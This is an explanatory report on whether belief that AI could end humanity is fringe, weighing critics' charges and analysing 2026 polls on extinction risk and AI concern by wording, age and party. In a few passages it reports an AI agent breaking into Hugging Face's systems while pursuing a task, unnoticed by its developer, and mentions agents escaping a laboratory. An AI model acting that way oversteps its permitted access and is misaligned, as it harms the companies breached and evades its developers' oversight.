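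Trump's posts of 14 September were much less specific. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, as NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reports, and blamed "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia. He assured a conference by phone that day that "the robots will not be taking over". But he also conceded that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*.

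Some of the harshest criticism comes from the left. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs and communities in Silicon Valley. They include effective altruism, transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the race to build human-level AI come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that people in the race use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

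These critics mostly mean that the movement's beliefs are fringe. The charge that it secretly holds power is hard to reconcile with other meanings of the word, such as having little influence. Open Philanthropy has funded AI policy fellows who went on to work in the Department of Defense and for the Senate Commerce Committee. If donors really do shape newspaper coverage and federal policy, the advocates they fund have more access to power than almost any other group of comparable size.

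Several of the charges also conflict, because a hoaxer doesn't believe his own story and a cult member does. Andreessen avoids the contradiction by saying that some people believe the story and others profit from it. The Dossier writer who describes the two camps concedes that most "doomers" in the field are sincere, and says there is no secret conspiracy.

Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while those who suspect a cartel think the rules would make the same companies rich. Either could happen, depending on the rule. A compulsory audit costing $10 million would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. A ban on the largest training runs would hurt the leading companies most. The cartel charge is therefore a reasonable worry about audits and licences, but a poor explanation of why Callender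 wants advanced AI development to stop completely.

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* disputes that TESCREAL is a single ideology. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Gebru and Torres, who consider the ideology dangerous, also count Andreessen among its believers. Yet he is one of the main people behind the cult charge, and he accuses those who want to slow AI down of causing deaths that AI could prevent. Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and few advocates would want anything stricter.

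Brennan points out that Torres objects to the network raising funds, working with governments and coaching people to talk to journalists. "All social movements do these things," Brennan writes. Adelstein finds the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggest, and adds that when rich people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks, and that AI also has enormous potential to do good.

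Besides questioning the advocates' motives, Andreessen argued that AI cannot want to kill anyone because, like a toaster, it is not alive and has no goals. He also asked what evidence could show that the advocates were wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near.

The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly good answer to Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Jesse Singal cites it as a low-stakes example of what the advocates had long described, in which a system does harm without malice because it single-mindedly pursues a task. He adds that OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until Hugging Face told it. But the break-in is not evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone, and it is still fair for Andreessen to demand a testable warning sign from people as certain as Soares.

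Singal also answers what he calls the "weirdo argument". The computer scientist Cal Newport had written in the New York Times that apocalyptic talk is how rationalists discuss AI, so it does not mean they have seen evidence that others haven't. Rationalists are a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason with less bias. Newport contrasted them with calmer people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who has called the warnings "made up". Singal admits that the community is odd and that he donates to effective altruist causes, but he thinks the community's oddness isn't evidence about AI. He also doubts that Huang is neutral, since few people would lose more money from a slowdown.

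### The marketing charge

Some critics think the warnings serve to advertise AI. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reports that plenty of experts suspected hype intended to raise Anthropic's value before its initial public offering. Andreessen made a subtler version of the charge in 2023, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

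The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is that employees resign in order to speak. Coxon wrote in his posts, "This is not a marketing stunt", and Hinton had left Google three years earlier, also to speak freely. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to say that the company's product is dangerous is probably not trying to sell it.

In reply, allies of the Trump administration and the industry theorised that AI safety nonprofits had worked with Coxon on his exit to win favourable regulation, and cited past ties between such groups and Anthropic staff. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He had not expected the posts to spread so far, and said that nobody could manufacture such a response.

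His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that the people who stayed are. Amodei still runs Anthropic and would gain from a successful share sale, whatever he believes. Even so, frightening people is a risky way to sell software. The chief executive of Ketryx, which makes compliance software for medical-device manufacturers, told the Journal that about half its customers had raised anxieties about AI in calls that week. Executives at other companies had begun to wonder whether their employees' fears would slow the adoption of AI.

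The advocates gained something from the alarm. Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books on the Wednesday than he usually sells in a week, and Palisade Research received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000. These sums are small compared with the value of an AI company, though they matter more to a nonprofit.

The marketing charge is irrelevant to how many people share the fear. Even if it were entirely true, it would give people a reason to discount what AI companies say about their own products, but not to discount Bengio, who is a university professor, or Callender on the pavement outside OpenAI.

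### Small protests and an attack

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for a demonstration called Stop the AI Race. Transformer reported that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, most of them men and nearly all of them white. The crowd was far smaller than those of the nuclear freeze campaign, which had filled the streets of New York. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke that only makes sense to people who know that GPUs are the chips used to train AI.

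The size of a protest mainly shows how many people care enough to attend, and people can share the protesters' views without attending. A critic could still fairly say that a movement with majority support should be able to draw a large crowd, though one of the protesters' demands, that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does, is hard to turn into a slogan.

The movement's habits may also have kept the crowds small. For years AI safety researchers preferred closed meetings and long technical essays to public campaigns, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. In a survey two years before the protest, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the movement's biggest mistakes, mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Akshyae Singh, who helps run a training programme for people who make videos about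 AI safety, summed up the public's usual response as "Who are you guys?"

Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

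The attack gave new force to an old accusation. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that cults tend to end in violence, and that the advocates' own logic pointed that way. Someone certain that a company will kill eight billion people could plausibly persuade himself that burning down its offices is justified. The accusation is about what a belief in extinction may lead people to do, so it is relevant to whether the movement is dangerous but hardly to whether the belief is rare.

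PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned it quickly. Much of the praise for the attack came from outside the movement, from social media users who disliked rich technology executives and joked about paying the suspect's bail. On this evidence, the organised advocates were less tolerant of violence than some of the general public.

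Brennan had earlier argued that if one person in ten thousand thinks death threats against critics of effective altruism are acceptable, critics will receive them, but it is unreasonable to blame the other 9,999. The same reasoning applies to a public chat server that anyone can join.

Some of the violent talk may not have come from advocates. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer". Two weeks before the attack on Altman's house, "Jonathan Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

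## How many people think AI could end humanity

The case against the fringe label relies on polls in which most Americans say AI may endanger humanity. In five national polls from 2026, pollsters asked about human extinction or something close to it, and the share who gave a worried answer ranged from 27 to 73 per cent. Samples of a thousand people or more don't differ that much by chance, and most of the gap comes from differences in the questions.

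### The polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 73 per cent of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

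Earlier that month Public First, a London research firm, had polled American adults for the news organisation Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, which several outlets rounded up to two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is too strong a word for these results, since the most common of the three worried answers was "moderate".

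The figures are much lower when pollsters ask whether the risk is high or extinction is likely. In October, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In early summer, 27 per cent of voters had called extinction likely in the poll that Jain reported for The Argument, an online magazine. In late winter, YouGov had asked about "a technology" rather than AI, and 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

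The table sets the five polls side by side. Words in quotation marks come from the published reports.

| Poll | Question | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
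| Politico and Public First | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online, ±2.2 points | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate", 22% very small or none |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Risk of "human extinction due to the growth of AI" | Published 21 October | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | 33% "high risk" |
| The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
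| YouGov | Concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18 February–1 March | 2,177 adult citizens, opt-in online panel, about ±3 points | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat, 26% not very, 19% not at all |

Quinnipiac has long polled by calling random phone numbers. Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and provides internet access to households that lack it. Random samples produced both the highest figure in the table and nearly the lowest, so opt-in panels can't be the main reason for the gap.

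The published margins of error aren't quite comparable. Quinnipiac's is 3.5 points, while the simple formula gives 2.8 for its 1,202 respondents, presumably because Quinnipiac allowed for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. In July it was weighting its samples by party and 2024 vote as well as by region, gender, age, education and race, according to its notes to an earlier poll (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Public First's margin of 2.2 points matches the simple formula for 2,064 people, with no allowance for weighting. A point or two either way hardly matters beside a 46-point gap.

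Public First also put its question to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the survey. The French figure was 62.3 per cent, almost the same as the American one, and only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried, according to Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026). Americans stood out more in the share who thought humanity's destruction almost certain, which was 17 per cent. The average across the six countries was 12 per cent, which implies an average of about 11 per cent outside the United States.

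### Concern, possibility and likelihood

People can be very concerned about something they think is improbable. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that has run several surveys on AI, argued that answers to YouGov's April 2023 question on concern about AI ending the human race might have reflected how probable respondents thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these. Extinction would be about as bad as anything could be, so even someone who thinks it a remote possibility has reason to say they are concerned.

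Quinnipiac's question also contained two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and the verb "threaten". Nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it, so a person can agree that AI could potentially do the same without expecting it to kill anyone.

Polls that used this kind of wording in 2023 produced similarly high figures. In a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). Two months earlier, 61 per cent of 4,415 adults had said in an online poll that AI could threaten civilisation, Gizmodo reported.

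YouGov's 2026 question covered any technology, including AI, so if anything it should have drawn more worried answers than Quinnipiac's question about AI alone. It drew 32 percentage points fewer. Some of the difference may be due to events, since YouGov polled before the Hugging Face break-in, and some respondents may not have thought of AI at all. But YouGov's "will cause the end" is also a much stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten". Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 per cent were concerned, about the same as among everyone else, so the calm that Byrnes found among his chief executives may not extend to the rest of the industry.

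Some survey questions are about harms short of extinction or come with a condition. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects the safeguards to work could give that answer and still expect no harm. Respondents might also count mass unemployment as significant harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most adults in a mid-September 2026 YouGov poll for CBS worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is a fear about loss of control, and a single fatal accident would justify it.

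The result also depends on which answers the pollster or reporter counts. Public First's majority of 63 per cent includes everyone who chose "moderate" or above. Counting only "significant" and "almost certain" gives 37 per cent, which is close to ABC's 33 per cent for "high risk". Both Public First figures are reasonable summaries of the same answers.

### A nurse who says 10 per cent

Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone this century. She tells Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a one in ten chance of something that would kill her children frightens her. She picks "moderate" from Public First's list of risk levels, and tells YouGov that she is somewhat concerned.

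ABC's question is harder for her. She would call a 10 per cent chance of dying in an operation high, but ABC's list also includes hacking and the loss of many jobs, which seem far more likely to her. She decides the risk of extinction is not high by comparison. When The Argument asks whether extinction is likely, she says no without hesitating.

Her answers put her in the worried majority in two polls, the worried minority in a third, and the unworried majority in the other two, though she never changed her mind. An advocate could cite some of those answers to show that she shares the fear, while a critic could cite others to show that she doesn't.

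Real people's estimates vary enormously. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From 2,407 responses, the researchers estimated that the average answer among American adults would be 26 per cent. But the median was 15 per cent, the commonest answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of adults would say exactly zero. These figures are compatible because a few very high answers pull up the average. Imagine ten people who give the following estimates, in per cent:

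0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 25, 55, 60, 83

The ten people's answers average 26 per cent, with a median of 15 and a most common answer of 1. If everyone at 5 per cent or above feels concerned, seven of the ten are concerned. If a moderate risk starts at 10 per cent, six see at least a moderate risk. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, three think extinction is likely. The people and the cut-offs are imaginary, so they are not evidence about opinion in 2026. But they show how the same public could give answers close to Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, Public First's 63 per cent and The Argument's 27 per cent without contradicting itself.

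Asking for a number has its own problems. Some people say "50 per cent" when they mean that they have no idea, which pushes up the average. The format can also change what people appear to believe. In the previous survey by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 66 per cent of Americans chose "not at all likely" from a list of words, five times the share who put the chance at exactly zero in the later one. The later question asked about the chance by 2100, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that people who think the chance is 1 per cent see "not at all likely" as the nearest option on the list.

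Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 per cent of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. A YouGov survey that month set no time frame, and 44 per cent called extinction very or somewhat likely. That was nearly as many as the 46 per cent who were concerned about it, so people don't always separate concern from likelihood. According to *AI can do a lot of things*, an Android Central column on a later YouGov poll for Yahoo, most Americans think AI will destroy humanity "one day", which could be centuries away.

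### Agreeable, careless and alarmed respondents

Acquiescence bias can be large. The Pew Research Center once asked people whether they agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, and 55 per cent did. When Pew asked other people to choose between military strength and diplomacy, only 33 per cent chose military strength.

The bias is most likely to raise agreement with the CAIS statement, which pollsters usually present by itself. They could reduce it by pairing the statement with an opposing one, such as that governments should focus on dangers they already know are real. Quinnipiac and Public First gave respondents a scale instead, which helps, although a question about AI destroying humanity may still lead some people to think that experts expect it to happen.

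Carelessness is a bigger problem in opt-in panels, where some people click through a survey to collect the reward. In 2022 Pew asked members of an opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 per cent of those under 30 said yes. Very few people hold such a licence, so nearly all of those answers must have been false.

Careless answers distort small percentages most. If 5 per cent of respondents in an online poll choose among five options at random, they add about one percentage point to each. That would hardly affect a majority, but inattentive respondents could make up a substantial part of a very small group. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent of Trump voters and 17 per cent of Harris voters chose "almost certain" in Public First's poll. Random clicking would produce such an even split, but so would a sincere fear that cuts across party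 lines. Carelessness is unlikely to account for most of the 17 per cent.

Some people may also hide their fear to avoid seeming unhinged. Rethink Priorities looked for signs of this in 2023, in one of the few studies of what people think others believe about AI. Respondents guessed what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent and the average was 18 per cent, while only 9 per cent said they believed this themselves.

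Respondents overestimated how many other people feared imminent extinction from AI, if those people were answering honestly. In the imaginary office where everyone secretly feared AI, workers would have underestimated it. The researchers also considered that people might have slightly under-reported their own belief, which would make the guesses more accurate. Either way, there was no sign in 2023 of a majority who feared imminent extinction and thought they were alone.

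The timing of the September polls probably raised their figures, but it is hard to say by how much. Public First began interviewing on 13 September, five days after Coxon's resignation and one day after Amodei's essay. Quinnipiac began interviewing 11 days later, and its release opens with a mention of the recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Argument's poll ended before the Hugging Face break-in. Its 27 per cent is lower than ABC's 33 per cent in October, but "likely" and "high risk" are different enough to explain the gap even if opinion did not change.

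A question asked more than once is better evidence of whether opinion has changed. In late September, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The summer's events had apparently done little to change this broader judgement, although fear of extinction could still have risen.

### Agreement with the CAIS statement

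Several pollsters have used the exact words of the CAIS statement, so their questions differ little in wording. In June 2023, days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 per cent of American adults agreed with it, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. When the researchers asked about support instead of agreement, 58 per cent said they supported it.

These figures are estimates for all American adults, based on answers from users of Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. The researchers worked out how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, then used the known make-up of the population to predict how all adults would answer. Like simpler weighting, this method corrects only for known differences between the respondents and the population.

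The estimate of 59 per cent lies between the 70 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll and the roughly 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cited for comparison. Age may explain part of both differences, because voters are older on average than all adults, and Rethink Priorities had found that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement. Age can't fully explain the Harvard result, because Rethink Priorities still expected a majority of people aged 18 to 24 to agree. Harvard students are unusual in many other ways, and a student association ran the survey, so their answers are a poor guide to young Americans in general.

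People can disagree with the statement without thinking that AI is safe. In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31.2 per cent who disagreed into themes. One comment could contain several themes.

The most common objection, given by 36 per cent of the dissenters, was that other priorities mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another 21.6 per cent thought AI was not a threat yet, including one who said their phone's voice assistant still couldn't take dictation reliably. Smaller groups trusted people to control AI (8.8 per cent) or emphasised its benefits (8.8 per cent). Only 2.9 per cent of the dissenters compared the idea to science fiction.

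Only 23.4 per cent of the dissenters said that AI would not cause extinction. They made up about 7 per cent of the whole sample, but more people must have thought so, since nobody asked the others directly. Even some of these dissenters feared AI in other ways. One thought governments using it on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue system. Critics are therefore wrong to count every dissenter as a sceptic about AI risk, just as advocates are wrong to count every supporter as believing that extinction is likely.

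Polling supports the advocates much less when people compare AI with other dangers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42 per cent of adults would choose nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI, which also ranked below climate change and an asteroid impact.

This is compatible with 59 per cent of respondents agreeing with the CAIS statement two months later. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and nuclear war has a 15 per cent chance will choose nuclear war as the more likely cause, and can still agree with the statement.

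However, many AI safety advocates think AI is the greatest danger, and in 2023 that opinion was rare enough to call fringe. The 4 per cent figure dates from when ChatGPT had been public for less than five months and no AI agent had yet broken into another company's systems. It describes well what Americans believed then, but it is a weak basis for calling the same opinion fringe in the autumn of 2026.

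### A weak belief and a strong one

The weak version of the belief is that there is a real chance of AI ending humanity. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is probably too high, because people could say they were worried while thinking extinction very unlikely. YouGov's 41 per cent is probably too low, because YouGov asked what a technology will do. Public First's 63 per cent comes closest to measuring the weak belief, although the news may have raised it by several points. Allowing for that and for differences in wording, between 50 and 70 per cent of American adults held the weak belief in the autumn of 2026.

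The strong version of the belief is that AI will probably end humanity. The best direct evidence is The Argument's poll, in which 27 per cent of registered voters held this view. ABC's figure of 33 per cent is more likely to be an overestimate, because it may include some people who would call a 10 per cent chance high. Rethink Priorities found that only 22 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, but YouGov's respondents in 2023 were more willing to call it likely when no deadline was given. A reasonable range for the strong belief is a fifth to a third of American adults. At most about 17 per cent were nearly certain, which is closer to Soares's position, and some of them were probably clicking at random.

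## How general concern has grown and who shares it

Pollsters have seldom repeated a question about human extinction in the same words, so it is hard to say how that fear has changed. They have asked for much longer about general concern, with questions that name no particular danger, such as whether AI will do more harm than good or whether it worries people more than it excites them. Some respondents may be thinking of a superintelligence and others of a chatbot that does their children's homework, so we can't tell from their answers how many people agree with AI safety advocates. We can tell whether the public became worried recently or was worried all along.

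### Repeated questions, 1987 to 2026

Because wording strongly affects poll results, the table compares results only within each of six American poll series. Two series come from Monmouth University Poll (2023). The other four come from Pew Research Center (2026), Quinnipiac University, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026). Gallup carried out its surveys with Bentley University, and Research!America campaigns for medical research.

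| Pollster | Answer | Share of Americans giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | Very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 44% (April 2015), 55% (January 2023) |
| Monmouth | AI would do society more harm than good | 42% (April 2015), 41% (January 2023) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
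| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Research!America | AI presents significant risks to their quality of life | About 33% (2020), 49% (2026) |

Between Monmouth's polls of April 2015 and January 2023, worry about AI and the survival of the human race rose by 11 points, while the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed. The 2023 poll had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points. The margin of error on the change between the polls would be perhaps 7 or 8 points, so the rise in worry is probably real. In April 2015, OpenAI did not yet exist, and 30 per cent of Americans had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". By January 2023, ChatGPT had been out for two months,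 and the share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI had risen from 12 to 35 per cent.

People had apparently become more afraid of the worst outcome without becoming more pessimistic about AI overall. News coverage doesn't obviously explain the fear, since Monmouth found that people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

Pessimism about AI is also much older than chatbots. When the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans the same question about harm and good in 1987, 39 per cent expected more harm, close to Monmouth's figure 36 years later. The share of optimists changed more, falling from 20 to 9 per cent, while many more people came to expect equal amounts of harm and good.

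Pew's figure rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, and nearly all of the rise took place between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, when few people had tried it. By August, many had, and they had also heard Hinton's warnings and the CAIS statement. The chatbot and the warnings arrived so close together that Pew's figures can't show which worried people more. Pew had reworded its question after 2021, but the 2022 result was almost identical to the 2021 one, so the new wording did not cause the jump.

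### The dip in Gallup's series

In Gallup's series, concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 and then rose by 8. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52 per cent chose this answer and only 9 per cent said AI did more good than harm, so most of the people who stopped expecting more harm after 2023 probably moved to the middle answer.

Concern likely dipped in part because the first shock wore off. The 2023 survey was taken in the year of the CAIS statement, when many people were encountering capable chatbots for the first time. Over the next two years, more of them used the technology and nothing terrible happened to them. The share of Americans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly also rose over that period, reaching 31 per cent by 2025, but it fell to 27 per cent in 2026 as general concern rose again.

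Pew found a smaller fall, from 52 to 50 per cent, which could be due to chance. This may be because Pew asks about feelings, and someone can still feel uneasy about a technology after deciding that it does less damage than they had feared. The wording also matters, because Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, which some people may dislike even if they are content with the present amount.

American concern about AI jumped in 2023, then levelled off or fell for two years. In 2026 it was higher again in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls and about the same in Pew's. Advocates and critics can therefore support different claims by choosing different dates, since concern is much higher than in 2021 but was no higher in Gallup's 2026 poll than in its 2023 poll.

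Part of the recent increase may come from people who previously had no view. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expected more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points, while the share who offered no opinion fell by 7 and the share who expected more good than harm fell by 4. Research!America asks people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks, including lost jobs, lost privacy and abuse of data. Fewer people were unsure in 2026 than in 2020, but the share choosing the positive statement also fell, from about 52 to 43 per cent, and is now smaller than the share choosing the one about risks.

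### Before and after September 2026

Concern had already risen again before the events that put the advocates on front pages. Quinnipiac recorded its highest figure in March 2026, four months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Pew interviewed people in late June, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered Gallup's results in July. Coxon's resignation can't have caused these results, though existing concern may help explain why so many people read his posts.

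Quinnipiac's September poll, taken about two weeks after he resigned, found no further rise in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews between 18 and 21 September, gives a different impression of the same month. Both can be right, because YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, while Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives. A farmer who reads that AI agents have escaped from a laboratory may decide the risks are more serious than he thought, but still expect AI to do him no more harm than before.

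Many Americans were still worried after the news moved on. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In it, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Without an earlier result for the same question, the poll can't show whether concern had risen or fallen since September. Quinnipiac's late-September figure is the latest in the table, and only asking the same question again could show whether that level lasted.

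### Young adults

In Pew's surveys, the overall share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has changed considerably in two age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026 among under-30s, and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are wider for a single age group than for the whole country, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too big to be chance.

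As a result, age now makes much less difference than it did in 2023, when Americans over 65 were 19 percentage points more likely than those under 30 to be mainly concerned. By 2026 the difference was 4 points. The middle-aged have become the least worried age group in Pew's surveys, although nearly half of them are still more concerned than excited.

The dip in concern that Gallup found was brief among young adults. The share of those aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2024, then rose to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of this age group with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

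Other polls also find that the youngest adults are worried, but differ on whether they are more worried than older adults. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Their report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 57 per cent of those aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 per cent of those over 65. Quinnipiac found almost no difference in March 2026, when 55 per cent of Generation Z (adults born since 1997) and 58 per cent of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) expected AI to do more harm than good.

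People slightly older than the youngest group are often more hopeful. In Research!America's 2026 survey, 60 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 chose the statement about risks, but only 37 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 did. That gap is suspiciously large for neighbouring age groups, and Eom and colleagues found a gap of only about 5 points in how risky the two groups thought AI was. But they also found that people aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to think AI would greatly benefit society. A 32-year-old with an established career may see AI as a useful tool, while a 20-year-old student may see it as competition for a first job.

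Pew's and Gallup's results fit this explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent, and Gallup found a similar rise in a single year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) describes older Americans as more unsure. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30 per cent of those born before 1946 had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good.

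The change among young adults does not necessarily bring them closer to AI safety advocates. In a 2023 Monmouth poll, 46 per cent of adults under 35 were worried about the survival of the human race, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Later that year, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement. These results are now old, and young people may have changed their minds about extinction as well.

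### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In the 2023 online poll in which 61 per cent of adults saw a threat to humanity, 70 per cent of Trump's 2020 voters thought AI posed risks to civilisation, compared with 60 per cent of Biden's, Business Insider reported. Pew had also found Republicans more concerned since 2021, but the gap had closed by June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) gives figures of 50 per cent for Republicans and 51 per cent for Democrats, counting independents who lean towards either party.

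Whether there is a gap between Republicans and Democrats now depends mainly on whether pollsters ask how strongly people are concerned. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 52 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats expected more harm than good from AI, a difference of 7 points. Yet only 28 per cent of Republicans were *very* concerned about AI, compared with 49 per cent of Democrats. Half of Republicans were somewhat concerned, so 78 per cent of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 89 per cent of Democrats.

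YouGov found a similar difference in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". But in October 2025, Eom and colleagues found the parties within 2 points of each other on whether AI was very or extremely risky for society. Both questions measured how strongly people felt, so wording can't fully explain the different results. The parties may have moved apart between the two surveys.

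Partisan differences in concern may depend partly on who is in power. Republicans were more concerned while Biden was president, and the difference disappeared after Trump, who promotes AI, returned to office. People may worry less about a technology when they trust the government that oversees it. Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax appeared four days before YouGov began its interviews. They could have persuaded some of his supporters, but they can't have created the gap because Quinnipiac had already found one in March.

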